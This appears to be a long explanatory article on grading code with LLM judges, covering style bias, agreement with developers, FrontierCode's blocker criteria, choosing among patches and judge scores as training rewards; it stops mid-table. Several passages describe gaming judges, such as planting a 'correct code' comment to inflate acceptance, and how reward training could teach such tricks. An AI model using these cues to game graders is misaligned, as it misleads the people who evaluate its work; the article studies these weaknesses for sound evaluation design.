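Logging, which records what a program is doing, correlated even more strongly with unexpectedly high scores (0.71), and error handling also correlated with them (0.54). When Faros AI added about nine lines of logging, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches without fixing the underlying fault, scores fell by an average of 0.05. Similar additions lowered scores by 0.07 in JavaScript and TypeScript and by 0.03 in Go, and larger additions lowered them further. Most of the loss came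 from criteria about keeping the change within its intended scope.

Adding these features would therefore be a poor way to game this judge. They also cannot explain most of the differences between models, because only 3% of the failed patches contained logging and 10% contained error handling.

Faros AI concludes that the judge responds to the code's overall structure, meaning how a model divides up the logic, which abstractions it chooses and how it fits the pieces together. It calls this an inference, reached by ruling out other causes. The experiments added or removed individual features but never changed a patch's structure. A direct test would rewrite one model's failed patches in another model's style without changing their behaviour, then check whether the scores changed with the style.

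### Could the high-scoring failures be closer to correct?

There is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. Some systems' failed patches may deserve higher scores because they come closer to solving the task. Faros AI presents the harness comparison as its strongest evidence of style bias, on the grounds that the underlying model stays the same. But a harness also affects how well a model works. This table adds the solve rates that Gerek and colleagues list for leaderboard entries with the same models and harnesses:

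| Model | Harness | Average score of failed patches | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | 0.68 | 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tools | 0.62 | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 0.47 | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Agentless | 0.61 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent | 0.40 | 26.0% |

For both models, the harness whose failures scored lowest also solved the fewest tasks. The Claude comparison may also mix model versions, because the SWE-agent entry dates from June 2024 and the other two used a version released that October.

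The figures in Gerek and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap this explains. The gap of 0.48 between the weakest system's passing and failing patches shrank to 0.06 for the strongest. Passing patches had fairly similar scores across systems, so the average score of failures rose by roughly 0.42 as the solve rate rose from 25% to 79%. That is about 0.008 for each percentage point. If the trend is a straight line, the harness gaps should be:

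- GPT-4o: 13.1 points × 0.008 ≈ 0.10
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 16.5 points × 0.008 ≈ 0.13

Differences in ability could therefore account for about half of the 0.21 gap for GPT-4o and somewhat more for Claude. This estimate is rough, because the trend could itself include some style bias if stronger systems also write in a style the judge prefers. Still, not all of the 0.21 gap should count as a style offset.

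Gerek and colleagues found that, among patches that passed no fail-to-pass tests, ranking the systems by average score gave almost the same order as ranking them by solve rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968, where 1 is a perfect match. This would be expected if better systems produce failed patches that are closer to correct. A typical task has only one fail-to-pass test, so a patch can fix most of a bug and still pass none. But the tests cannot confirm this explanation, because they do not show which of these patches are closer to correct.

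Closeness is a much less convincing explanation when the weaker system scores higher. On SWE-bench Pro, the model that solved 16% of the tasks scored higher than the one that solved 33%. It happened again among four newer systems on other tasks, where average scores for patches that passed no tests differed by 0.10. The system with the highest average had solved 60% of the tasks, and the one with the lowest had solved 66%.

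These reversals are the best evidence for a style offset, although Faros AI gives no margins of error for them. The models also failed different tasks, and a model that solves only 16% of tasks fails many easier ones, where partial credit may be easier to earn. Gerek and colleagues checked for this on SWE-bench Verified by comparing failures on the same tasks, and the ranking hardly changed. The audit describes no such check for SWE-bench Pro.

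The same paper offers separate evidence that form affects scores. Among patches that passed their tests, those that resembled the reference patch averaged 0.87 and those written differently averaged 0.78. The comparison measured how much of the reference patch's code structure each patch shared, ignoring variable names. The gap was widest on criteria about which parts of the project to change, which suggests that some rubrics reward the developers' approach. A system that tends to make changes the way a project's developers do would benefit from this repeatedly. However, some of the patches written differently may have had faults that the tests missed.

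Material added alongside a change may also affect its score. In the Django task where the judge scored four identical changes to a setting inconsistently, eight other systems made the same effective change but added documentation, a test or a stray file. Six of them scored 0.24 or less. The judge marked those six as failing four criteria about the program's behaviour, even though those criteria depended only on the setting. The additions may have caused this, but so may the judge's inconsistency.

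### Why the results on comments differ

A comment praising the code raised the share of wrong Python programs that GPT-4o accepted by 12 percentage points, while similar comments changed the Faros AI judge's average score by 0.003. The two experiments differ in several ways, and no study has tested those differences one at a time.

Gerek and colleagues' validation used GPT-5.4, a much newer judge than GPT-4o. Shahriar and colleagues' results suggest that recent commercial models respond less than older ones to claims about who wrote the code, but show that they still respond to other cues when asked for a single verdict. The newer model is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

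The form of grading probably matters too. Moon and colleagues asked one broad question, and a comment that reads "correct code" appears to answer it. A rubric contains narrower questions, such as whether a median function averages the two middle values of an even-length list, and a general claim of correctness is not evidence for that. A rubric can also penalise additions that an open-ended judge might reward. Farrag cites a 2024 study by Tong and Zhang in which a judge was too strict because it required unnecessary error handling. The Faros AI judge lowered its scores when unnecessary error handling was added to patches.

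The amount of code may also matter. The Python programs in Moon and colleagues' study averaged about 350 characters, so one comment was a noticeable part of the text. A comment in a patch is probably a smaller part of what the judge reads, because the judge also sees an issue description, changes to existing code and a list of criteria.

The audit's experiments show that comments, logging and error handling do not raise this judge's scores on failed patches. The judge could still favour one system's code over another's because of its style, since a model's choices about structure remain even after every comment is removed.

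### When a style offset changes a ranking

A style offset can reverse the order of two systems only if it favours the weaker one by more than the real difference between them. If it favours the stronger system, it exaggerates the lead but leaves the order correct.

Suppose a system solves a share t of the tasks, its successful patches average a score of p, and its failed patches average f. Its overall score is:

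S = t·p + (1 − t)·f

The following example uses invented scores, with a gap of 0.10 between the two systems' failures, as in the audit's four newer systems. Assume that the whole gap comes from style:

| System | Tasks solved (t) | Successful patches (p) | Failed patches (f) | Overall score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 66% | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.748 |
| Y | 60% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.770 |

The judge ranks Y first, although X solves more tasks. X would need to solve more than 73% of the tasks, a lead of about 13 points, to overtake Y. Faros AI similarly found that its judge could reliably separate systems whose scores differed by about 0.07, which corresponded to about ten percentage points in solve rate. Faros AI now treats smaller differences as ties.

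Grading more tasks does not correct a wrong ranking, because the offset is present in every batch. It only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Running the tests on some of the tasks lets graders estimate the offset and correct for it. In the formula, an offset that affects only failed patches also matters less as the solve rate rises, because fewer patches fail.

A planted cue can have an even larger effect if the judge is susceptible. At its error rates on Python, GPT-4o would accept 70.4% of programs from a system that is right 70% of the time and adds no comments, and 70.6% from a system that is right only half the time but labels every program "correct code". If both systems added the comment, GPT-4o would accept 79.2% of programs from the better system and 70.6% from the other.

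For the same reason, a style offset matters little when a judge chooses among several patches from one model using the same harness. The patches share most of their style, so any advantage from it is roughly equal for all of them. Faros AI reports that the effect of style on such choices was no greater than chance. Choosing between patches from different models is riskier, even on a single task, because the style offset can differ between models.

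## Judging quality: do judge models agree with developers?

A good judge of code quality gives each aspect of style the same weight that developers do. Current judge models often do not, but it is hard to measure how far off they are because developers also disagree with one another.

### Predicting what users chose

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested 13 judge models on choices that people had made while programming. Their framework, TRACE, uses about 500 choices from each of three settings:

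- completion, where a code editor offered two continuations of the user's code and the user inserted one
- chat, where a visitor to Chatbot Arena compared two replies to a coding request
- editing, where the user highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two results.

Each judge received the same context as the user and picked the better answer. Most judges compared every pair in both orders. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of all pairs on which the judge agreed with the user. Pairs where the verdict changed with the order apparently count as errors in this number. The second number excludes them.

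| Judge | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.6% / 68.1% | 38.8% / 54.0% | 52.4% / 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% / 62.7% | 40.8% / 53.4% | 51.6% / 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.4% / 62.2% | 41.6% / 53.8% | 57.6% / 65.6% |
| Skywork Critic (trained as a judge) | 48.6% / 63.3% | 32.0% / 56.1% | 51.6% / 61.9% |
| Atla Selene 1 (trained as a judge) | 46.0% / 62.0% | 30.4% / 54.4% | 24.4% / 67.4% |
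| Majority of human annotators | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

A score below 50% on the first measure is not necessarily worse than guessing, since a judge that guessed independently each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. On the second measure, the best judge in each setting scored 6 to 18 points above the 50% expected from guessing. However, this measure can make a judge with strong order bias look better than it is. Dividing Atla Selene 1's first chat figure by its second shows that it gave the same verdict in both orders on only about 36% of pairs, and its 67.4% covers only those pairs.

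The human figures come from only 30 pairs per setting, so they have a margin of error of 13 to 17 points. They also combine several people's opinions, while each judge works alone. The human lead is fairly clear for completion. In chat, the human figure of 70% is too close to the best judges' scores on stable verdicts to show a difference. The editing figure suggests a limit on how high any judge could score, because the annotators' majority vote disagreed with the user on a third of the edits.

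### Comparing human and judge weights

Accuracy figures do not show why a judge and a user disagree, so Mittal and colleagues first drew up ten criteria for each setting, such as "explicitness and clarity". They based the criteria on differences that a language model identified between answers and on reasons that three engineers gave for their own preferences. GPT-5.1 then compared the two answers in every pair on each criterion i, recording sᵢ = 1 if the second answer was better, −1 if the first was better, and 0 if they were equal.

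The researchers used these scores in a logistic regression, which predicts a choice from a weighted sum. Leaving out any constant term, the model is:

P(second answer chosen) = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀)

As in the Chatbot Arena correction, σ turns a number into a probability. The researchers fitted the model once to the users' choices and once to each judge's choices. Each fit gives a set of weights β. Subtracting the users' weight for a criterion from the judge's weight shows whether the judge gives that criterion more or less weight than the users do.

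In chat, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini gave the explanation of the code 0.328 more weight than users did, and domain-specific detail 0.740 less. If users split evenly between a reply with a better explanation and one with more domain-specific detail, the logistic model predicts that o3-mini would choose the better-explained reply σ(0.328 + 0.740) = 74% of the time.

Across the judges as a group, eight of the 30 criteria had significantly different weights from the users'. The main differences were:

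| Setting | Judges overvalue | Judges undervalue |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat | Explanation of the code | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity |
| Editing | No clear pattern | Explicitness and clarity |

In chat, judges preferred longer explanations, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Users preferred shorter ones and cared more about whether a reply fitted their particular problem.

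In one completion example, a function counts how many days in a row a stock price has stayed at or below the current day's price. One answer handled every day in a single loop, and the other set the first day's result explicitly before starting the loop. Five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the single loop, but the user chose the explicit version.

The editing results are less uniform. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity significantly less weight than users did, while Skywork Critic gave it significantly more.

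Comparing 13 judges on 30 criteria gives 390 comparisons, of which about 20 would look significant by chance at the usual 95% level. The study found 35. The eight group-level differences are therefore better evidence than any single judge's result. All of the weights also depend on GPT-5.1's scores for the code. These scores were consistent when repeated (a correlation of 0.91), but this does not show that they match a developer's view of clarity.

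### Telling a judge what users value

A judge can improve if its prompt describes these differences. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,785 comparisons in which users could prefer either answer or call a tie. With an ordinary prompt, the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, matched 60.4% of the users' votes. The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a separate set of votes, along with the judge's verdicts and reasons, and had it write a short guide to what the judge kept missing. Adding the guide to the prompt raised agreement to 64.4%. A longer procedure, which also compared the answers criterion by criterion and discarded comparisons whose results changed with the order of the answers, reached 66.3%.

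Five existing methods that generated a rubric and scored each answer separately matched only 48% to 55% of votes, fewer than the judge with no rubric. Much of that loss came from scoring the answers separately. When the judge instead compared them directly on each criterion, the best of the five methods rose from 55.0% to 61.8%.

### Why agreement needs a human ceiling

Whether 66% is a good result depends on how often another developer would match those votes. That rate is a practical ceiling for a judge, and it is easy to underestimate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens.

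Researchers often measure how closely a judge model matches the median of several people's ratings, then compare that with how closely the people match one another. If three developers rate a function's readability as 2, 3 and 4, a judge that rates it 3 matches the median exactly, while every pair of developers differs by one or two points. The judge seems better than the developers only because the median is easier to match than another person's rating. A fair comparison measures each person against the median of the others.

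The researchers applied this to 124 Java methods that nine computer science students had rated for readability. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Students with one another | 0.23 |
| Mistral Large with the students' median | 0.28 |
| Each student with the median of the other eight | 0.40 |
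| Claude Opus 4.8 with the students' median | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the students' median | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 with the students' median | 0.17 |

Mistral Large scored above the incorrect baseline of 0.23 but below the correct one of 0.40, although the latter difference could be due to chance. The three newer models scored significantly below 0.40. CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that each combine several verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.52 and 0.46, which is not significantly different from a student's score. Neither was consistently better than a single model when the researchers extended the comparison to code summaries and commit messages, the short notes that describe a change.

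A single agreement figure can also hide differences between easy and contested items. When six raters scored how well commit messages explained the reason for a change, their overall alpha was a respectable 0.69. But on half of the messages, the ratings spanned at least two points on a five-level scale, and alpha was only 0.40. On those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, compared with 0.57 for a human rater excluded from the median. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 outperformed people.

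Comparing a judge model with human raters only on contested items makes the raters look unreliable, because the items were chosen for the raters' disagreement. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than the human raters at judging whether a summary covered the content. In a check by He and colleagues, a person took the judge's place, and disagreement between the other two raters determined which summaries counted as contested. The person had an even larger lead than GPT-4-turbo did on the same summaries. Such a lead is therefore not evidence that a model judges difficult cases better than people do.

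For anyone who needs a single number, the paper proposes Human-Ceiling Agreement. It is 0 for a judge that scores at random and 1 for a judge that is as close to individual raters as they are to one another. For item i, let Cᵢ be the average distance between two human ratings, Dᵢ the average distance between the judge's rating and the human ones, and Rᵢ the distance expected from random scoring. Each item has a weight wᵢ = max(0, Rᵢ − Cᵢ), and the score is:

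HCA = Σwᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σwᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

The paper gives an example with a scale of 1 to 5 and random scores that are equally likely to take any value:

| Human ratings | Judge's rating | C | D | R | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 5 | Any | 2.67 | – | 1.73 | 0 |

The people in the last row disagree more than random scoring would, so the measure excludes that item. The other two items give (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60. Even this measure could not rank judges of readability, because the students agreed with each other only slightly more than random scoring would.

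Distance from an average rating can mislead in the same way as agreement with a median. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 software experts compared 2,944 pairs of Python snippets on a six-point scale. Two experts rating the same pair differed by an average of 1.74 points. Llama 3 70B differed from the experts' average rating by only 1.54 points, but this does not show that it was closer to individual experts than they were to each other. Similar distributions of ratings can also mislead. GPT-5 mini's ratings were distributed much like the experts' overall, but it often gave them to different pairs.

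A fair ceiling also doesn't show the direction of the remaining errors. Two judges could each match users on 65 of 100 pairs, with one judge's errors random and the other's all favouring longer explanations. Telling them apart requires an analysis like TRACE's.

### Refining a rubric until judge and people agree

Developers may disagree less if they share precise definitions. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, built a benchmark of 129 tasks from real sessions with coding agents, and a rubric with 11 dimensions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. They refined it in stages:

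1. Two experienced developers scored the same finished programs independently. The researchers clarified the rubric wherever the scores diverged and repeated the process.
2. A third person read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the programs, and set the reference scores.
3. A judge received the human rubric, but its scores did not match the reference well. The researchers rewrote its instructions over several rounds, spelling out what evidence to look for and how serious a defect had to be.

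The judge could draw on evidence from running the programs as well as from reading the code. These are the kappa values for some of the dimensions on 56 programs:

| Dimension | Two people | Judge and a person | People and reference | Judge and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Information presentation | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Feature richness | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
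| Interface and interaction | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Robustness | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Readability | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| All 11, weighted | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Against the reference, the judge is close to the human level on architecture and feature richness. The architecture result holds up when the judge is compared directly with a person, but the feature richness result does not, because the two people agreed with each other much better than the judge agreed with either. The judge came near the human level on feature richness only because both people scored well below the reference. Comparison with the reference also favours the two people in general, because the third person saw their scores before setting it. The direct comparison avoids this problem, and the judge's overall kappa is still less than half the human figure.

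Shi and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time on whether a score should be zero or above zero, compared with 92.9% for people. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 93% of the reference scores are above zero, a judge that never gives a zero will also agree 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0. The researchers also seem to have measured agreement on the programs they used to refine the instructions, so agreement could be lower on new programs.

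### Whose taste counts

All of these studies compare judges against someone's opinion, and whose opinion they use affects which judge looks best. TRACE uses the opinion of the person who asked for the code, who knows the problem but may choose quickly and never see the code again. The completion data includes only cases where the user took the second option, because people may accept the first without reading the other. If users also overlook bugs, a judge that puts more weight on function than they do could be the better guide to quality.

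A maintainer has to work with the code for years and may value clarity or a small change over a quick answer. Maintainers' judgments also vary. Those in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. The experts in Mokhova and colleagues' study differed most about comments, by an average of 1.93 points. A model's stated preference may not predict its choices. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini which style it preferred and then showed it matching snippets, its choice agreed with its stated preference only 25% of the time.

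A team can narrow these differences by writing down its conventions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) studied the instruction files that developers write for the AI code editor Cursor, and found rules on naming, formatting, preferred functions, and where files should go. Judges seem to handle explicit rules better than matters of taste. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 85% of the time on whether a submission broke a stated requirement, with a kappa of 0.71. Some conventions can be checked without a judge. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) turns project rules into small programs that find the code each rule covers and check whether it complies.

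Written rules can also differ from what a team does. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tests agents on 40 small projects where the instruction file specifies one convention and the existing code consistently follows another. The paper's remedy is to add a sentence instructing the agent to follow the code and report each conflict. A judge needs the same guidance, because a patch in such a project can't follow both the written rule and the existing code.

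## Combining tests and judges

A grader can check much of what a maintainer looks for by running something, such as a test that the median of 6 and 5 comes out as 5.5. The rest needs a reader, because a judge model or a person has to decide whether `s` is a good name for a sorted list. This suggests that graders should run every check they can and use a judge only for what is left.

Instead of dividing the questions between tests and a judge, one can put the same question to both and accept only the programs that both pass. Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong programs, the judge accepts 30%, and each rejects 5% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, requiring both to pass a program cuts false acceptance to 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% but raises false rejection to 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because wrong programs that pass the tests tend to be hard for a judge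 to spot too. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong Django patches that had passed their tests, even at high effort. At that rate, false acceptance would fall only from 10% to 4.5%.

### How FrontierCode divides the work

FrontierCode, the benchmark of whether code is fit to merge, splits the grade for each task into separate criteria and chooses a method for each. Cognition released the first version in June 2026, with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers who wrote the tasks spent more than 40 hours on each one. The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The grading uses six methods:

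| Criterion | What the grader does | What settles the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | Adds hidden tests to the project and runs them | Test results |
| Commands | Runs the project's build, linter or other checks | Whether the command reports success |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail | Test results |
| Adapted tests | Has a model fit the tests to the submission's names and wording, then runs them | Test results, after the model's edits |
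| Scope | Compares the patch with limits on files, lines and sometimes the part of a file it may change | Fixed rules, or a model for changes within a file |
| Code quality | Has a model read the patch against a written criterion | Whether the model's score reaches a threshold |

Running the agent's own tests on the old code shows whether they could have caught the bug. Suppose the agent has to repair Program B, the median function that fails on lists of even length. A test on the list 3, 1, 2 passes both before and after the repair, so it doesn't show whether the repair worked. A test that requires 5.5 for the list 6, 5 correctly fails on the old code. But a test that requires 7 fails there too, so the agent's tests also need to pass on the repaired program. Both checks can still miss a mistake that the code and the test share. A faulty repair that returns the lower middle value, 5, will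 pass a test that expects 5, so the hidden tests are still necessary.

Over-strict tests can be adapted to details of the submission. Cognition built a tool called mutagent that does this with a language model. If the agent names its function `middle_value`, the model can change the call in the hidden test while still requiring a result of 5.5. This could allow a working solution to pass in the Pylint task, where the tests import `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions.

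The model may change too much. If it replaces the expected 5.5 with the 6 that Program B returns, a wrong program passes. Mutagent can also edit the submitted application's code to fit the tests, which could accidentally repair a bug. Adaptation weakens the invariance argument, because a model reads the submission before the tests run. A comment claiming that the upper middle value is correct could influence which expected results the model keeps. One safeguard is to run the adapted tests on the old code and confirm that they still fail, as Aggarwal and Hu did with their loosened tests.

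Limiting how many files and lines a patch can change is a deliberate way to grade style. A patch that also reformats three unrelated files may behave exactly like one that doesn't, but it takes longer to review. These limits are easy to check, and persuasive wording can't change the result, although a strict line limit can reject a patch that is long for a good reason.

### Blockers, and a warning in two parts

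Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, such as readability. If a solution fails any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Here is an invented rubric for the two median programs, in which the blockers also carry weight:

| Criterion | Method | Blocker | Weight | Program A | Program B |
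|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right result for even-length lists | Test | Yes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Right result for odd-length lists | Test | Yes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear variable names | Judge | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Useful docstring | Judge | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score without the blocker rule | | | | 5/7 = 0.71 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Score with the blocker rule | | | | 0.71 | **0** |

Without the blocker rule, Program B's presentation brings it close to Program A. The rule prevents presentation from making up for a wrong result, so style bias can affect only the order of solutions that pass every blocker, provided that no blocker depends on a judge.

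Blockers can also cover matters that ordinary tests miss. One FrontierCode task comes from a C++ project called `jsonschema`. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It must then use this function for every warning in the project. Some warnings have several lines, and a blocker requires the whole message to go through the function. In simplified form:

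```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. A test that compares their output must pass both or fail both, but the second version fails the blocker and scores zero. Cognition objects that the second version assumes `LOG_WARNING` will always print to standard error. If a developer later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line of each message will go there.

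The criterion resembles an over-strict test, since the task description doesn't mention messages with several lines. But the description does ask for a single function to handle all warnings, and splitting a message defeats much of the purpose of having one. Whether splitting a message deserves a zero or a small deduction depends on the maintainer's standards. A grader could test for this future maintenance problem without a judge's opinion, by temporarily making `LOG_WARNING` write to a file and checking that the entire message arrives there.

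Blockers also make grading errors more serious, because a solution loses its whole score if one blocker wrongly fails it. If each blocker wrongly fails 2% of good solutions, independently of the others, a task with seven blockers rejects 1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 13% of them, and a task with ten rejects 18%. Cognition tries to catch such errors before it uses a task. The task's author writes a deliberately wrong solution designed to pass and a valid solution that differs from the reference. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the rubric spreads out their scores. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looks for other ways to exploit the rubric.

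Cognition is inconsistent about how well this works. At the start of its announcement, it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. A false positive rate covers only false acceptances, but Cognition later applies the same 81% to all misclassifications and compares FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". If a benchmark made 10 false acceptances and 30 false rejections, removing 81% of the false acceptances would leave about 32 errors, while removing 81% of all errors would leave about 8.

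The comparison also predates the repair of SWE-bench Pro. Cognition sells a coding agent and has a commercial interest in FrontierCode's reputation. When it launched the benchmark, it had no plans to publish the tasks, because models might then train on them. That is a good reason, but it makes the 81% hard for outsiders to check.

### Current scores

At the June launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. It also put more emphasis on *thoroughness*, meaning requirements that an agent could infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a parallel piece of code, the agent should fix both. These criteria target a common false acceptance, in which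 a patch handles the reported case and misses a related one. They also demand things that the task does not state, so they need careful review. These are the scores on both versions, with each model at its best effort setting:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
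| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These percentages are average scores, not pass rates. A solution that fails a blocker gets zero and no solution gets more than 100%, so the share of solutions that pass every blocker is at least as high as the average score. At least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions on the newer version therefore passed every blocker.

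The scores depend on the coding harness and the scoring rules as well as the model. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, models run in various harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. Version 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for looking up the solution on the internet.

FrontierCode does not appear to strongly favour SWE-2, even though SWE-2 is Cognition's own model. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company made it by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 scores 5.8 points above Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points above it on version 2.0. Its lead on three other benchmarks is between 4.5 and 5.8 points. If FrontierCode strongly favoured SWE-2, the gain there would probably stand out more. SWE-2 also falls from third place among these eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

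### Choosing among patches

A system that has made many attempts at the same bug has to choose one without access to the hidden tests. *R2E-Gym* compared ways of choosing on SWE-bench Verified, using an open model with 32 billion parameters that solved 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt. With 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so no method of choosing could score higher than that.

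The researchers built a grader of each kind. For the test-based grader, they trained an agent to study the project and write a script of ten tests for the reported bug. A patch's score was the number of these tests it passed, or zero if another candidate did better on the project's existing tests. For the judge, they trained a smaller model to answer YES or NO after reading the task, the patch and the record of the agent's work. The judge's score was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

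| Way of choosing a patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt, no choice | 34.4% |
| Judge that sees only the patch | 37.6% |
| Judge that also sees the agent's record | 42.8% |
| Tests | 43.7% |
| Judge and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Judge, existing tests and newly written tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect choice | 64.4% |

On their own, the two graders did about equally well but had different weaknesses. The tests often produced ties. For most tasks, fewer than a fifth of the newly written tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the wrong ones. Many tests never reproduced the bug, and others failed even on the correct solution. A few were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

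The judge's scores rarely tied, but they depended on more than the patch. The paper's experiments mainly support the view that the judge relies on the agent's record of its own work, which is narrower than the abstract's claim that such graders often rely on "stylistic features". Removing the agent's written thoughts lowered the judge's result from 42.8% to 41.4%, and removing the rest of the record as well lowered it to 37.6%. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the agent's actions and their results, which can include real evidence such as test output.

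The researchers also examined one faulty SymPy patch that the judge accepted. The judge's attention was highest on the agent's claims that it had fixed the issue and handled edge cases. One case cannot show how often such claims sway a judge, and high attention does not prove that they caused this verdict.

The combined method keeps only the n patches with the highest judge scores, then adds each one's judge score to the number of new tests it passes. Here is an invented example with n = 3, in which all four patches do equally well on the existing tests:

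| Patch | Judge score | New tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 8 | **8.8** |
| 3 | 0.7 | 8 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 9 | Excluded |

The judge score lies between 0 and 1, so it can break the tie between Patches 2 and 3 but can never outweigh one more passed test. It also excludes Patch 4, which would have won on tests alone. Excluding patches this way protects against toxic tests but risks losing a good patch that the judge underrates. Skipping this step lowered the share of tasks solved from 51.0% to 49.8%.

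Writing better tests was also a good use of computing time. Increasing the number of attempts to fix each bug from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Running the test-writing agent five more times instead raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually took less computing time than further attempts at a fix.

Later work supports using a judge to choose among patches, since the judges in Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison chose better patches than model-written tests did. It does not suggest that a judge can replace hidden tests, because even Shen and colleagues' reviewers, which could write and run their own tests, missed many of the wrong patches.

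However, the reviewers' objections were often useful. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three reviewer models, classified the objections, and no person checked their work. By their count, in most of the 205 rejections of wrong patches, the reviewer named the defect that the stricter test catches. Another program could turn such an objection into a test and run it, so the verdict would no longer depend on trusting the reviewer. This would not settle every case, because in most of the 27 mistaken rejections the reviewer objected to behaviour that the official fix shares. Running the code would confirm that the behaviour exists, but someone would still have to decide whether the issue requires anything different.

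### Judge scores as training rewards

Training a model on a judge's scores is riskier than using them to choose among its patches, because the model's style can change in response. Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average for several attempts at the same task, so a bonus for style cancels out unless only some of the attempts receive it.

Suppose two attempts both fail to do the task, and the judge gives one 0.5 and the other 0.6 because it prefers the second one's structure. The baseline is their average, 0.55, so the first attempt is 0.05 below it and the second is 0.05 above it. Training will make the second attempt's structure more common, although neither program works. Over many tasks, a preference too small to affect a leaderboard could become a habit in the trained model. With a judge as susceptible as GPT-4o was to the comment "correct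 code", adding the comment would increase the reward about as much as raising the share of working programs from 50% to 70%, and would be much easier to learn.

How a developer combines tests with a judge affects this risk. In the following invented example, V is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it does not, and J is a judge's score for quality:

| Program | V | J | Average of V and J | V × J |
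|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, plain | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
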